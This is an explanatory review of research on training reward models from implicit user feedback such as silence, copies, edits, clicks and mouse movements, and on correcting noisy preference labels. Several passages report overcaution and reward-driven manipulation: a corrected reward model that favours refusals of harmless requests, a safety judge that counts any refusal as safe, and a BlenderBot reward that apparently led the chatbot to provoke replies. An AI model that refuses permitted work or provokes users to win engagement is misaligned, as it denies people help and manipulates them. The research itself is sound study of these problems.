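The labelling model's assessment of the answer enters at an earlier point. Peng and colleagues describe their labelling as conservative, with neutral as the default when the evidence is weak, but the instructions in their appendix are less strict. For an unclear message such as "Okay, next question", they allow the labelling model to record positive engagement if it rates the answer as good, or explicit rejection if it rates the answer as poor. These labels enter the data as user reactions, although they reflect the AI's assessment.

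The paper does not give the number of labels produced this way, but it may be large. The 12,310 additions increased the positive examples by 29%, which implies there were about 42,000 before. The finished dataset, WildFB, has about 186,000 examples, so before the additions there was roughly one positive for every three negatives, compared with one for every seventeen in the first sample. The labelling model's own judgments and changes in the category definitions could each explain part of this difference.

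In what amounts to a second check, Kongsilp's study had another language model, Qwen3-32B, label 30,000 reactions from WildFB, a dataset that was supposed to have excluded unclear reactions. Its labels matched the originals 81% of the time on whether a reaction was favourable or unfavourable, but it labelled about half of the reactions unclear.

### Learning from grades instead of pairs

The four remaining levels become grades from 1, for explicit rejection, to 4, for explicit satisfaction. Because each answer has its own grade, Peng and colleagues don't need preference pairs. Their reward model estimates three probabilities for each answer: that its grade y is above 1, above 2 and above 3. Training reduces this penalty, known as an ordinal loss:

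penalty = −Σ [ 1(y > k) log P(y > k) + (1 − 1(y > k)) log(1 − P(y > k)) ], for k = 1, 2, 3

Here 1(y > k) equals 1 if the grade is above k and 0 otherwise. The score is 1 plus the sum of the three probabilities.

Suppose the model gives the deposit answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, for a score of 2.7. The penalty is about 0.84 if the recorded grade is 3, 1.24 if it is 2, and 3.44 if it is 1. The loss therefore penalizes larger misses more heavily, without assuming that the steps between grades are equal. If the labelling model misreads an impatient "next question" as a rejection, the large penalty from that wrong label will lower the score sharply.

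### Why 572 labels mattered

Users often complain when a chatbot refuses a request, even when it was right to refuse. For example, a person who is refused help with a crime may write "you didn't answer my question". The labelling model correctly recognises this as negative feedback, but the label is a misleading guide to how the chatbot should behave.

Peng and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b check the negative examples for justified refusals, and corrected about 572 of them, or 0.3% of the dataset. They then trained a version of their smaller, 4-billion-parameter reward model without the corrections. They tested both versions on choosing the better of two responses, where guessing would score 50%.

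| Reward model | Harmful request, refusal is better | Harmless request, helpful answer is better |
|---|---|---|
| With the corrections | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Without the corrections | 28.5% | 97.0% |

Without the corrections, the model did much worse than guessing on harmful requests. It had learned to associate refusals with low grades, so it chose an answer over a refusal nearly every time.

These few labels had a large effect because they were concentrated among justified refusals. Such refusals are rare in the data, and users who react to them nearly always react badly, so the model was trained on little evidence that a refusal could be good. On chat, mathematics and coding, where the other 99.7% of the labels provided plenty of evidence, removing the corrections changed accuracy by one percentage point or less. An average error rate for the whole dataset would not have revealed this problem.

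But the corrections also lowered accuracy on harmless requests by 25 points, as the model more often preferred a refusal when it should have preferred help. The corrected model is better overall if the two kinds of mistake matter equally, but it seems to have learned to favor refusals in general, and only partly to tell when they are justified. Han and colleagues found the same bias in their heart-based reward model. Filtering the data barely helped, so they relied on a separate safety reward.

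### WildReward's benchmark results

On standard tests of reward models, the 8-billion-parameter WildReward was competitive with eight models trained on conventional preference pairs, some of them much larger. It did best on the hard version of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can choose the factually better response regardless of length and style. It scored 69.7%, compared with 62.8% for the best conventional model. It also narrowly led on a test of factual correctness, with 65.6% against 64.4%.

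It did less well on RewardBench, scoring 86.0%, and seven of the eight conventional models did better. On a test of agreement with human preferences it scored 62.5%, behind four of the eight. Although the model was trained on users' reactions, it was better at predicting correctness than preference. Peng and colleagues suggest this is because real users complain about long answers that turn out to be wrong. The labelling model's own assessment of answer quality may also have contributed.

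They also compared datasets of equal size drawn from different numbers of people. A dataset with ten times as many users consistently produced a better reward model, which supports collecting reactions from many people instead of a few annotators. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B, using WildReward to choose the best and worst of eight answers to each of about 20,000 requests. The model's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, while training with ArmoRM, a conventional reward model, raised it to 60.4.

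### Edits, replies and complaints

An edit contains more information than a grade, because it shows what the user wanted instead. Suppose the tenant asks for a letter to the landlord and softens its tone before sending it. The new version is probably better than the draft, but it may still cite the wrong law. The method in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker, Brantley and colleagues, 2024) only requires the edited text to be better than the model's draft, not perfect.

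Misra and colleagues compare three ways to train a model on the same edit. A developer can train the model to imitate the edited text, treat the edited text and the draft as a preference pair, or train the model to produce drafts that need less editing.

These methods treat an unedited draft differently. Imitation teaches the model to write the same draft again, and the cost method scores it as perfect. But in a preference pair, the chosen and rejected texts would be identical, so the terms in the DPO formula cancel and the example has no effect on the model. A developer may therefore decide what silence means just by picking a training method.

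In an earlier paper, *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) studied 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot, a social chatbot from Meta. One rule labelled a chatbot message good if the person replied and bad if the person left. Another labelled it good only if the reply had at least 20 words. They trained a model on each kind of label and used it to pick the best of 20 candidate messages.

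Human judges preferred messages produced under the 20-word rule to the original chatbot's by 12 percentage points. The rule based on any reply brought no improvement and increased the share of controversial messages from 17% to 24.5%. Pang and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have been provoking people into answering, and they note that long replies can be angry too.

*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds training data from complaints, which are easier to find than praise. In the *WildFeedback* data, about 12% of conversations contain dissatisfaction and 5% contain satisfaction. DRIFT ignores silence and uses each answer that drew a complaint as the rejected half of a preference pair. The chosen half is a new answer that the model generates when given the complaint and an instruction to improve.

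The method assumes that the new answer is better, although no user has seen it. This is often plausible because the complaint shows what went wrong, but the model could repeat the mistake or make another. After two rounds of training on about 11,000 complaints, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 48.7 to 51.7 on WildBench, a test based on difficult requests from real users. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, another test of chatbot answers, rose from 37.7% to 46.6%. Because *WildFeedback*'s labels miss about half of the messages that express dissatisfaction, DRIFT probably trains mainly on the complaints that are easiest to recognise.

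### Mouse movements and gaze

Chang and colleagues tried to learn from people who had not yet typed anything. In a study published in June 2026, 59 paid workers asked chatbots about topics of their choice. About every tenth of a second, software recorded the position of the mouse and used a webcam to estimate where the worker was looking. In 695 of the tasks, the workers saw two answers side by side and said which they preferred.

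Reward models given only the text predicted these preferences with about 55% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. The answers came from capable chatbots on topics the workers did not know well, so few had obvious faults. A model that also used the recordings reached 64%. People tended to spend longer on the answer they preferred and to read further into it.

The gaze data contributed little. Accuracy was still about 63% without them, but fell to 61% without the mouse data. People have to scroll through a long answer, so mouse movements roughly follow their reading. Mouse data are also easier to collect, because a company can record them on any computer without asking for camera access.

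The 64% figure is probably somewhat too high because Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful measurements by looking at all the data, including the comparisons they later used to test the model. Accuracy was 61% when they included every measurement. People may also linger over an answer because it is confusing, so a model trained to hold their attention could learn to write less clearly.

### What users know they are signalling

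Users who press thumbs-down know they are judging the answer, as do people who write "you forgot to mention the limitations". A programmer who presses Tab means to accept the code. In these cases the label roughly matches something the person meant to express, though they may think they are addressing only the chatbot.

It is less clear whether users mean their edits as feedback. A tenant who softens a letter to get a deposit back may not think of the change as a comment on the draft. Some companies also track what happens after the edit. Cursor, for example, measures whether its coding agent's changes stay in the user's code. A programmer who deletes a function a week later is unlikely to think of the deletion as feedback.

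Users can hardly know how a system will label their silence, since different systems can give the same silence opposite labels. A programmer has no reason to suspect that hesitating for more than ten seconds counts as a rejection, and most readers would not guess that scrolling slowly through an answer could count in its favour.

Companies can collect detailed data on people's behaviour with their knowledge. GitHub trained a model for Copilot, its coding assistant, on editing sessions recorded from volunteers inside the company, and found that a small set of high-quality edits produced better models than a larger, less carefully selected set. The workers in the mouse-and-gaze study also agreed to be recorded and had to calibrate their webcams before each session. Chang and colleagues warn that their results could encourage companies to track mouse and even eye movements without users' consent.

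## What can be inferred when users say nothing

A labelling rule gives every silence the same meaning, but how much a company can learn from silence depends on how often users react to answers that please them and how often they react to answers that don't.

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 600 please the user and 400 do not. It gets praise from 5% of the pleased users and complaints from 10% of the displeased users.

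| | Pleased | Displeased | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise or complaint | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Silence | 570 | 360 | 930 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The probability that a silent user was pleased is 570/930, or 61%. It was 60% before users had a chance to react, so their silence is very weak evidence that they were pleased. If 90% of displeased users complained, only 40 of them would stay silent, and the probability would rise to 570/610, or 93%.

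The visible reactions are a poor guide too. In the table, only 30 of the 70 (43%) are favourable, although 60% of users were pleased. Collecting more reactions of the same kind would not reduce this selection bias.

### The likelihood ratio of silence

Bayes' rule gives the general result. It is simplest in terms of odds, here the number of pleased users for each displeased one:

odds after silence = odds before × P(silent | pleased) / P(silent | displeased)

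A pleased user is silent unless they praise the answer, and a displeased user is silent unless they complain. The last term, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio, is therefore:

(1 − praise rate) / (1 − complaint rate)

In the table the ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, which raises the odds of approval from 1.5 to 1.58. With a complaint rate of 90%, the ratio is 0.95/0.10, or 9.5, and the odds rise to 14.25. Even if pleased users never praised anything, half of the displeased users would have to complain before silence doubled the odds. Silence is good evidence of approval only where a displeased user would probably have objected. This is a statistical counterpart to Simmons's condition that objecting be easy.

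However high the resulting probability, it concerns approval and gives the company no permission to train.

The formula also requires the reaction rates, which the company doesn't know. It sees 30 messages of praise, 40 complaints and 930 silences. From these it can conclude only that at least 30 users were pleased and at least 40 were not, so the share of pleased users could be anything from 3% to 96%.

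Real reaction rates are probably closer to the 10% case than to the 90% case. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examines nine weeks of logs from 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. The developers pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 0.6% of some 36,000 turns. A language model that read their follow-up messages found disapproval in about 7% of turns and approval in about 1%. If 60% of the answers had pleased the developers, as in the invented example, they would have complained about 17.5% of the answers that displeased them and praised 1.7% of those that pleased them. Silence would then raise the probability of approval from 60% to 64%.

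Complaints outnumbered praise by about seven to one in those messages, but ratings can be mostly positive. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that about three-quarters of the ratings users gave Anthropic's chatbot Claude in October and November 2024 were thumbs-up, and warns that people who rate answers are a self-selected group. The two products have different users, so the comparison is rough. Still, the balance of praise and complaint seems to depend partly on what users gain by reacting. A developer who types a correction may get working code in return, while pressing thumbs-down doesn't fix the answer.

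### When silence is bad news

If pleased people react more often than displeased people, the likelihood ratio is below 1 and silence is evidence of disapproval. This seems to have happened on the auction site eBay, where buyers and sellers could rate each other after a sale.

*The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback* (Dellarocas and Wood, 2006) analysed 51,062 rare-coin auctions from 2002. Buyers commented on 68% of them, and 99% of their comments were positive. But Dellarocas and Wood estimate that only 78.9% of buyers were satisfied. Nearly all the others were mildly dissatisfied, and few of them reported it. Many people believed that traders kept quiet for fear of retaliation, and a bad rating did make the other party more likely to post one in return.

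If only satisfied buyers posted praise, these figures imply that about 85% of satisfied buyers praised the seller, while about 3% of dissatisfied buyers complained. The likelihood ratio for silence is then about 0.15, so learning that a buyer said nothing lowers the probability that they were satisfied from 79% to about 37%. A rule that counted silence as approval would therefore be wrong about most silent buyers.

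Dellarocas and Wood could estimate satisfaction because each auction had two potential raters. They sorted the auctions into 25 patterns according to what each party posted and who posted first. In one pattern, covering 6,026 auctions, both parties stayed silent. They looked for the rates of satisfaction and reporting that best explained how common each pattern was. They show that this kind of problem has a unique solution when both parties can rate each other and nobody misreports. Chatbots don't rate their users, so a chatbot company would need some other source of information to estimate satisfaction.

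### Position bias in search results

Search engines have a similar problem when a user doesn't click a result. The result may be irrelevant, or the user may not have looked at it. Users look more often at results near the top, and the distortion this causes in clicks is called position bias.

The 2002 method of comparing a clicked result with the ones skipped above it doesn't fully solve this. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, point out that such comparisons can only favor a lower result over a higher one, so a model trained on them tends to reverse the ranking. They propose inverse propensity weighting, an older statistical technique that gives more weight to reactions that were less likely to occur. In search, the propensity p is the probability that a person looks at a given position, and each click at that position counts as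 1/p clicks.

Suppose two results each appear in 1,000 searches. Result A is always at the top, where everyone sees it, and is relevant to 30% of searchers. Result B is always in fifth place, where 20% of people see it, and is relevant to 60%. If people click whatever they see and find relevant, A gets 300 clicks and B gets 120, so raw clicks favour A. Weighting the clicks by dividing them by the share of searchers who saw each result gives 300/1 = 300 for A and 120/0.2 = 600 for B, which match the numbers of searchers who would have found each result relevant.

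Joachims and colleagues use these weights to assess a new ranking from old clicks:

estimated loss = (1/n) × Σ [position in the new ranking / p(position when clicked)]

The sum covers every clicked result in n searches. A lower loss is better because relevant results should be near the top. The estimate is right on average because a relevant result has a probability p of entering the sum and is weighted by 1/p when it does. Results without clicks don't enter the sum, so the developer doesn't have to decide what ignoring them meant.

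The developer has to know p, the chance that a user looks at a result. Joachims and colleagues measured it on a search engine for scientific articles by swapping the top result with one from a random position among the first 21 for a week. If a result gets 100 clicks at the top and 20 in fifth place over the same number of searches, people look at fifth place a fifth as often as the top, because the result is the same in both places. In later live tests, a ranking trained with weights based on p beat one trained without them in 95 searches, lost in 60 and tied in 102.

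Their simulations also show that more data can't replace the correction. As the number of clicks grew, the weighted method approached the performance of a model trained on complete expert judgements, while the unweighted method hardly improved. But the unweighted method did better on small datasets. With weighting, a click with a propensity of 0.01 counts as 100 clicks, so a few unusual people can sway the result, and developers often limit the largest weights to prevent this. Setting a small propensity somewhat too high does little harm, but setting it too low can make the ranking worse.

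### Learning from approval alone

A company that records only when users heart or copy an answer learns that some users liked what they got, but nothing definite about the rest. Training on such data is called positive-unlabelled learning. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) compares the data to medical records, which list the diseases doctors have diagnosed but don't show that a patient is free of all the others.

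Most methods assume that every positive example has the same chance c of receiving a label. For copied answers, this means:

P(copied) = c × P(liked)

Under this assumption, a model trained to treat uncopied answers as disliked still puts answers in the right order. Its scores are all too low by the factor c, and dividing by c corrects them. Labelling every answer without a heart as 0, as in the work on Meta's chatbot, would then give a usable ranking even if hardly anyone leaves hearts.

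The assumption is doubtful for chatbots. Suppose the tenant with the deposit dispute could receive either an explanation of the law or a letter ready to send to the landlord, and 60% of users would like the explanation and 60% would like the letter. Only 5% of those who like the explanation copy it, while 50% of those who like the letter do, because they need the text. Overall, 3% of users copy the explanation and 30% copy the letter. A reward model trained on copies would score the letter far higher, and the chatbot would learn to write letters for people who only wanted to know their rights.

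A developer who knew the two propensities could correct for them. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) describes how to train an unbiased classifier in that case. But the developer knows from the log only that users copied the explanation 3% of the time. That could mean that 60% liked it and 5% of those copied it, or that 6% liked it and half of those copied it. Bekker and Davis note that such data can't distinguish these cases without further assumptions.

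### How ImplicitRM estimates both unknowns

Wang and colleagues presented a method called ImplicitRM at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. It tries to learn from copies which answers users liked and how likely they were to react. The starting point is an equation for each answer:

Y = Y* × T

Y is 1 if the user copied the answer and 0 otherwise. Y* is 1 if they liked it, and T is 1 if they were inclined to give feedback. The company sees only Y. Y* and T divide the answers into four groups. The last column of the table gives the probability of each group for an uncopied answer, if the model initially estimates a 60% chance that the user liked it and a 5% chance that they were inclined to give feedback.

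| Group | Liked (Y*) | Disposed to react (T) | Copied (Y) | Probability if uncopied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Negative and active | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2% |
| Positive and passive | 1 | 0 | 0 | 59% |
| Negative and passive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 39% |

Wang and colleagues argue that existing methods each handle half of the problem. Standard positive-unlabelled learning allows for the possibility that users like answers without copying them, but it usually assumes that all liked answers are equally likely to be copied. Standard debiasing methods allow the chance of feedback to vary, but they need explicit ratings, both good and bad. Developers who apply them to copying data therefore have to treat every uncopied answer as disliked.

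ImplicitRM adds two small neural networks to a frozen language model. One estimates the probability p that the user liked an answer, and the other estimates the propensity t. For an uncopied answer, the probability that the user liked it anyway is:

p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

The method uses these probabilities as labels. A copied answer counts as fully liked, while the uncopied answer in the table counts as 59% liked and 41% disliked. The propensity network learns from the same groups, treating that answer's user as 2% active and 98% passive. After both networks adjust, the method recalculates the probabilities from their new estimates and trains them again.

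If t, the share of good answers that users copy, were 90% instead of 5%, the same uncopied answer would be given only a 13% chance of having been liked. Silence would then be strong evidence against the answer, because the user would probably have copied it if it were good.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on three datasets of rated answers and measured R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. The column for other methods includes positive-unlabelled learning and techniques for handling label noise.

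| Dataset | Silence treated as disapproval | Best debiasing method | Best other method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

ImplicitRM did much better than treating silence as disapproval, but its lead over the best existing method was smaller, between 0.03 and 0.05. Both parts of the correction seem to matter. On PKU-SafeRLHF, R² fell to 0.68 when the researchers ruled out liked but uncopied answers, and to 0.65 when they stopped the propensity network from learning.

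A 7-billion-parameter chatbot trained to respond safely using an ImplicitRM reward model gave safe responses to 93% of the harmful requests in a test called HarmBench, compared with 84% when the reward model had treated silence as disapproval. The AI judge counted any refusal as safe, so a chatbot that refused everything would have scored 100%.

### Is ImplicitRM unbiased?

Wang and colleagues describe their training objective as theoretically unbiased, meaning that the penalty computed from copies equals, on average, the penalty a developer would compute from users' true preferences. Their proof assumes that the group probabilities are correct, yet those probabilities depend on p, the quantity the reward model is supposed to learn. The proof therefore shows that the method would train correctly if it already had the right estimates, but not that it will find them.

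The procedure could fail on the explanation that users copied 3% of the time. Suppose the networks start by estimating that users like the answer 60% of the time (p) and copy it 5% of the time when they like it (t). The 3% of answers that users copied count as fully liked, and the other 97% count as 58.8% liked. The average is 60%, so training leaves p unchanged. Now suppose the networks start with p = 6% and t = 50%. The uncopied answers count as 3.1% liked, the average is 6%, and p again stays the same. Both pairs predict the copy rate exactly, and the procedure can settle on either.

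The equation doesn't determine which network estimates preference. Because Y* × T equals T × Y*, and the two networks have the same design and receive the same input, swapping them would not change the predicted copies. In the experiments, the preference network's output evidently ended up close to the ratings, but something other than the fit to the copies must explain that.

For those experiments, Wang and colleagues split existing ratings at the median into liked and disliked, and simulated who would react instead of observing real copying. HelpSteer's ratings were for helpfulness, UltraFeedback's were scores from GPT-4, and PKU-SafeRLHF's recorded how harmful an answer was. The 0.79 on PKU-SafeRLHF therefore measures how well the method recovered harm ratings, which may differ considerably from what users would have liked.

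The simulation also left out differences in how often users react to different kinds of answers they like. Simulated users always reacted to answers they liked and reacted half the time to answers they disliked. The researchers then hid some of the positive reactions at random to vary how much feedback was visible, so every liked answer had the same chance of a visible positive reaction, whatever kind of answer it was. Wang and colleagues say real data lack this uniform propensity. The simulation also fits poorly with their proof, which assumes that, for a given request and answer, whether the user reacts doesn't depend on whether they liked it.

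In a separate test of ImplicitRM, the share of liked answers that drew a visible reaction ranged from 10% to 90%. ImplicitRM's advantage over treating silence as disapproval was largest at 10%, which is encouraging. But on a service where one message in a thousand gets a heart, the share would probably be far below 10%.

ImplicitRM also assumes that users approve of any answer they copy, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. A user might copy an answer to ask a friend whether it was nonsense. ImplicitRM would still count the answer as fully liked, because its equation doesn't allow for a user copying an answer they disliked. Wrong labels like this need a different remedy from missing ones.

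### What can separate preference from propensity

*Unbiased Learning to Rank with Unbiased Propensity Estimation* (Ai, Bi and colleagues, 2018) had already proposed estimating relevance and propensity together from search clicks, without swapping results. Later work established when the two can be separated.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) model the probability of a click in *Identifiability Matters* as r(x) × o(t), where r is the relevance of a result with features x, and o is the probability that people see it under conditions t, such as its position. If the same result appears in both first and second place, r stays the same, so the ratio of its click rates equals the ratio of o for the two positions. A result that appears in both second and third place links those positions in the same way. The researchers prove that a model can recover relevance, up to a common scale, exactly when such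 links connect all the conditions in the data.

Clicks cannot reveal relevance if every result is shown under its own unique conditions. A model can then rate all results as equally relevant, attribute every difference in clicks to visibility, and still predict the clicks perfectly. ImplicitRM could fail in this way because its propensity network takes the whole request and answer as input, so it can give each answer its own propensity.

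The same result doesn't always have to appear in different positions. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, study a related type of model, common in industry, that adds a score for relevance to a score for position. They show that similar results in different positions can provide the links, as long as relevance changes smoothly with a result's features. This still requires that position can change while content stays the same, as when a search engine moves a page from first place to fifth. A chatbot can't make a letter less useful to copy without changing the letter.

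Joint estimation can go wrong even in search. *Feature-Enhanced Network with Hybrid Debiasing Strategies for Unbiased Learning to Rank*, a 2023 paper on real search logs, found that the propensities learned this way did not fall steadily down the page, as they should if people look less at lower results. The researchers suspected interference from other biases and invalid clicks, so they calculated the weights from click rates at each position instead. They could spot the error because they knew roughly what the propensities should look like. A similar error would be harder for chatbot developers to spot, because they have much less idea how often, for example, a satisfied tenant copies legal advice.

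One way to estimate how often users signal approval of answers they like is to look at answers they almost certainly liked. Bekker and Davis explain that if every example in a subgroup is positive, the share with labels gives the chance that a positive example in that subgroup gets labeled. A coding company might assume that programmers were pleased whenever the suggested code passed all their tests, and count how many of them copied it. The result would apply only to answers that people copy for similar reasons, so it would be of little use for advice about deposits.

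The company could also ask a random sample of users whether the answer helped. If 1,000 people replied and 60% said yes, the margin of error would be about three percentage points. The company could then check what share of the satisfied users had copied the answer, separately for letters and explanations. Asking a small sample would annoy far fewer people than asking everyone.

Some people would ignore the question, so silence would still be a problem. If 60% of the sample replied and 60% of those were pleased, the true share could be anywhere from 36% to 76%, depending on how many of the people who didn't reply were pleased. This range is wide but much narrower than the 3% to 96% that the company could infer from praise and complaints alone.

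## Training on preference labels that are often wrong

Estimating how often users react helps with missing labels, but some of the labels a company does have are wrong. A user may press the wrong thumb, or prefer the worse of two answers because it sounds more confident. Researchers call these errors label noise. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, put the usual share of wrong labels in real preference datasets at 20% to 40%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a lower range of 5% to 20% for most cases. The estimates may differ partly because it is hard to say which labels are wrong when people want different things.

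### Labels flipped at random

The simplest model of label noise assumes that every preference pair has the same probability, ε, of carrying the wrong label. A label can then favour A in two ways: a person prefers A and the label is right, or they prefer B and the label is wrong. Adding the two cases to the Bradley-Terry formula gives:

P(label favours A) = (1 − ε) × σ(r(A) − r(B)) + ε × σ(r(B) − r(A))

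If A's true score is 2 and B's is 1, people prefer A 73% of the time. If each label is flipped with probability ε = 0.2, the labels favour A only 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.27). A reward model that fits this figure will learn a score difference of 0.57 instead of 1. It still ranks A above B, as it would for any ε below one half, but it understates how much people prefer A.

Two modified losses are meant to account for flipped labels. Both work with DPO or with a separate reward model. L(w,l) is the ordinary penalty when response w is labeled the winner and response l the loser, and L(l,w) is the penalty if the label were reversed.

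Conservative DPO: (1 − ε) L(w,l) + ε L(l,w)

Robust DPO: [(1 − ε) L(w,l) − ε L(l,w)] / (1 − 2ε)

*Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) proposes the robust version and credits the conservative one to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell, a co-author of the original DPO paper. The table shows both versions at ε = 0.2, assuming that everyone really prefers A and that the model currently scores A higher by 1.

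| Loss | Label favours A (80% of labels) | Label favours B (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.51 |
| Conservative | 0.51 | 1.11 | 0.63 |
| Robust | −0.02 | 1.65 | 0.31 |

If every label were right, the ordinary penalty would be 0.31. The robust loss also averages 0.31, because it subtracts what the flipped labels are expected to contribute.

The conservative loss treats each label as only 80% certain, so a label favouring A stops raising A's score once the model gives A an 80% chance of winning. This keeps the model from becoming overconfident from a label it has seen only once, but it doesn't remove the effect of the flips. In the earlier example, where 73% of people prefer A, the learned score difference is 0.57 with ordinary training, 0.34 with conservative training, and 1, the true difference, with robust training.

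These figures assume plenty of data. With less data, the robust loss has a weakness because it makes every label push harder on the score difference. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues show that it raises every push by ε/(1 − 2ε), which is a third at ε = 0.2, while the conservative loss lowers every push by ε. In the table's example, the robust loss raises a correct label's push from 0.27 to 0.60 and a wrong label's from 0.73 to 1.06. The wrong labels therefore do more damage, and training comes out right only because the correct labels outnumber them. The push also never falls below a third, so a pair that appears only once can keep widening the score difference indefinitely.

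This gets worse as ε approaches one half. The extra push is 2 at ε = 0.4 and 24.5 at ε = 0.49, so the result depends on a small difference between large, opposing pushes. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues estimate that the amount of data needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2ε)². Compared with clean labels, training needs about 3 times as much data at ε = 0.2, 25 times as much at 0.4, and 2,500 times as much at 0.49. At one half, the labels are random and no amount of data would help.

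The developer also has to know ε. If they assume 30% when the true value is 20%, the robust loss turns a 73% preference for A into 85%. For true preferences stronger than about 83%, it widens the gap between the scores without limit. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing ε by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that works best on data held back from training. But labels held back from the same users contain the same kinds of errors.

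When the flips are random and the developer knows how common they are, the robust loss works well. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained a small language model to write positive film reviews, using 10,000 preference pairs with 40% of the labels flipped. A separate model scored the reviews for positive sentiment. After 1,000 training steps, the robust version scored 0.99, as high as a model trained on clean labels. Ordinary DPO scored 0.88 and conservative DPO scored 0.83.

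Wang, Liu and colleagues object that developers can't know the noise rate precisely. Their loss, UDPO, penalizes the model according to the probability of the noisy label, using the formula at the start of this discussion. Surprising labels affect the model much less under UDPO than under ordinary DPO. Suppose the model scores A higher than B by 5, and a label favours B. Under ordinary DPO, the label pushes the model towards B with a strength of 0.99, close to the maximum. Under UDPO with ε = 0.2, the strength is only 0.02. This is useful if the label is a mistake, but it makes it very hard for users to correct a model that is confidently wrong.

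They also prove that setting ε too high does no harm, but the proof assumes that, without errors, everyone would choose the same answer. If only 73% of people would choose A and the true noise rate is 20%, assuming 30% makes UDPO overstate the preference as 85%, just as the robust loss does.

### Errors that favour one answer

Users' mistakes follow patterns. People can judge a soup recipe by making the soup, but most tenants can't tell whether an answer about deposits cites the right law. They may choose the longer answer because it looks thorough, or the more confident one because it sounds expert. The errors also depend on who responds. A housing lawyer would notice the wrong law, but if most raters are first-time renters, the labels will contain their mistakes.

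Suppose a chatbot offers tenants a short, correct answer and a long answer based on another country's law. If the tenants had time to check, 60% would prefer the short one, while 40% would still prefer the long one for its clearer layout. In both columns of the table, 20% of the labels are wrong. The ranges show what share of the labels a company would usually see favouring the short answer.

| Number of labels | Errors are random | All errors favour the long answer |
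|---|---|---|
| 100 | 46–66% | 30–50% |
| 10,000 | 55–57% | 39–41% |

If the errors are random, more data makes the company more confident that the short answer is better, but if they all favour the long answer, it becomes more confident in the wrong conclusion. With only 100 such labels, the short answer still had a small chance of winning by luck.

Correcting for random flips makes this systematic error worse. The robust loss at ε = 0.2 would turn the random column's 56% back into the true 60%, but the other column's 40% into 33%. That second estimate moves further from 60% even though the developer has the error rate exactly right, because the formula assumes that mistakes are equally likely in either direction.

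*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that ordinary preference learning still ranks answers by their average value if the noise in people's judgements is independent and has the same distribution for every answer, except for some unusual distributions. A tendency to overrate long answers breaks this condition.

### Estimating the error rate of each pair

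Some recent methods let the error rate vary between preference pairs. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents FA-DPO, which estimates the probability that each pair's label is flipped, meaning that it marks the wrong answer as preferred. The estimate is based on the length of the answers, how predictable their wording is to a language model, and the gap between the model's scores for them. Training alternates between improving these estimates and improving the language model. When the estimated probability is above one half, FA-DPO treats the label as probably wrong and can train the model towards the answer the user rejected.

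To test it, Xu and colleagues flipped labels using a rule based on features of this kind, so that some sorts of pairs were much more likely to be mislabeled. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy is how often the trained model scored the better answer higher on clean test data. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to those of the model before preference training, counting a tie as half a win. ROPO, another robust method, gives less weight to uncertain examples and filters out suspicious ones.

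| Method | Accuracy, 20% flipped | Accuracy, 40% flipped | Win rate, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 73.9% | 65.0% | 56.1% |
| Conservative DPO | 75.2% | 65.7% | 56.1% |
| Robust DPO | 74.0% | 64.0% | 55.9% |
| ROPO | 75.8% | 66.6% | 50.3% |
| FA-DPO | 78.8% | 78.9% | 68.5% |

The older corrections barely helped at 40%, and robust DPO was slightly less accurate than no correction. This fits the deposit example, though here the flips followed a different pattern.

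FA-DPO's results probably overstate how well it would work on real labeling mistakes. Xu and colleagues flipped labels using the same type of rule that the method tries to learn, although they made the task harder by letting the method use only length. Its accuracy hardly changed when the share of flipped labels doubled, which suggests that it had largely learned the rule. Real mistakes may not follow such a regular pattern. The test closest to real conditions used a smaller model, Pythia-1B, and a dataset with only whatever errors it already contained. In that test, FA-DPO's accuracy was 73.1%, compared with 68.2% for ordinary DPO, but the win rate was about 67% for both.

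The method also can't represent the kind of error in the deposit example, because its features are the same whichever answer the user chose. It can learn that labels are unreliable when two answers differ greatly in length, but not that the mistakes favour the longer one. Its proof that the flip estimates converge assumes that the language model already predicts people's true preferences. Wang and colleagues relied on a similarly circular assumption in their proof for ImplicitRM.

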